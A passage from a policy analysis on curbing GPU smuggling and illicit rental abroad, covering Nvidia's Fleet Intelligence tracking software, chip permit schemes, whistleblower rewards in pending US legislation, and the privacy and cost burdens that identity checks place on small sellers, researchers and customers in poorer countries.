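On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The operator installs a program on its servers to read data about the GPUs and send it to Nvidia. The operator can then show the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips it has and where they are.

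Nvidia has given no start date. It also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed penalties for refusing to cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is under 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total in H100 equivalents.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence works on the H100 but can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine only on newer chips. The H100s that small hosts are likely to buy second-hand are therefore the hardest to verify. A new owner can also leave the software off, and Nvidia has little power over an owner who doesn't need its help or its next chips.

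The Chip Security Act might handle resales abroad better because the committee's version also covers transfers within a foreign country. If a Malaysian company sold a used H100 to another after the deadline, the requirement would seem to apply, though only "to the maximum extent practicable", which for an old chip may mean an inspection.

#### Limits on use

Heim and Egan mention a stronger idea, still at the research stage: chips that restrict who may use them and for what. For example, a chip might slow down unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital permit, and the issuer could refuse permits to owners without KYC records. The issuer would keep that power however many times the chip was resold, so this remedy should remain effective in a glut better than the others, but it would not affect chips people already have.

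Requiring chips to have a permit to operate would also create a remote off switch for computers that hospitals, banks and governments may depend on. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches, because hackers could exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. Supporters can reply that a permit could limit only very large clusters, but foreign buyers would have to trust the issuer never to change the limit.

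### Rewards for reporting violations

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would encourage people who know about violations to report them. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. It would pay 10% to 30% of the fine to a person whose original information leads to a successful case, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also protect employees who report their employers.

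The reward would be between $4 million and $12 million on the maximum fine of about $41 million for illegally renting 1,000 H100s for a year. That would give employees of a data center that had helped a customer hide a strong reason to come forward, regardless of who sold the data center its chips. The reward would be much less effective on a marketplace, where the host and even the platform's staff may not know who the renter is.

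### What lawful customers would pay

#### Privacy

An identity check creates a file that someone can steal. In 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents. A small GPU seller would probably protect such files less well than Coinbase did.

Sellers could reduce the risk by having a specialist company check the document and report only the result, but somebody would still have to store the records required by the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal. The proposal would also require each provider's program to cover how customers learn about the disclosure of their information, which would inform customers but not protect their data.

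#### Small businesses and researchers

Most compliance costs are fixed, so they take the largest share of revenue from the smallest sellers. A seller renting out 64 H100s 70% of the time at $2.35 per GPU-hour would earn about $920,000 a year. By the Commerce Department's figures, an identification program with 100 new foreign customers could cost up to $21,700 in the first year, or about 2% of that revenue. For a host with one eight-GPU server, the same program would cost 19% of revenue. Such a host would either ignore the rule or stop renting out its GPUs, which is another argument for putting the duty on the platform.

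Researchers often want a few GPUs for a few days, so the price of a check that takes two days can understate the burden on them. A university could open one account and take responsibility for its staff and students, but this would not help independent researchers, some of whom have good reasons for privacy, such as testing a company's AI model for security flaws.

#### Countries with poor identity documents

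GPU customers are more likely to have a valid ID that the seller's software can't read, or an address without a street name, than to have no official ID. According to the World Bank, about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, but more than half of them are children, and few of the others are likely to rent GPUs.

When a seller has to check a customer by hand, the check can cost more than a small rental brings in. The easiest solution is to refuse everyone from the customer's country. Banks have done much the same in poor countries, closing accounts that earned less than the checks cost.

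A lighter tier of checks would let a developer in Lagos rent a few GPUs with a phone number and a bank card. It would also let someone rent a single server for a cyberattack just as easily, so a government that mainly wants to trace attackers would lose most of the benefit of the checks.
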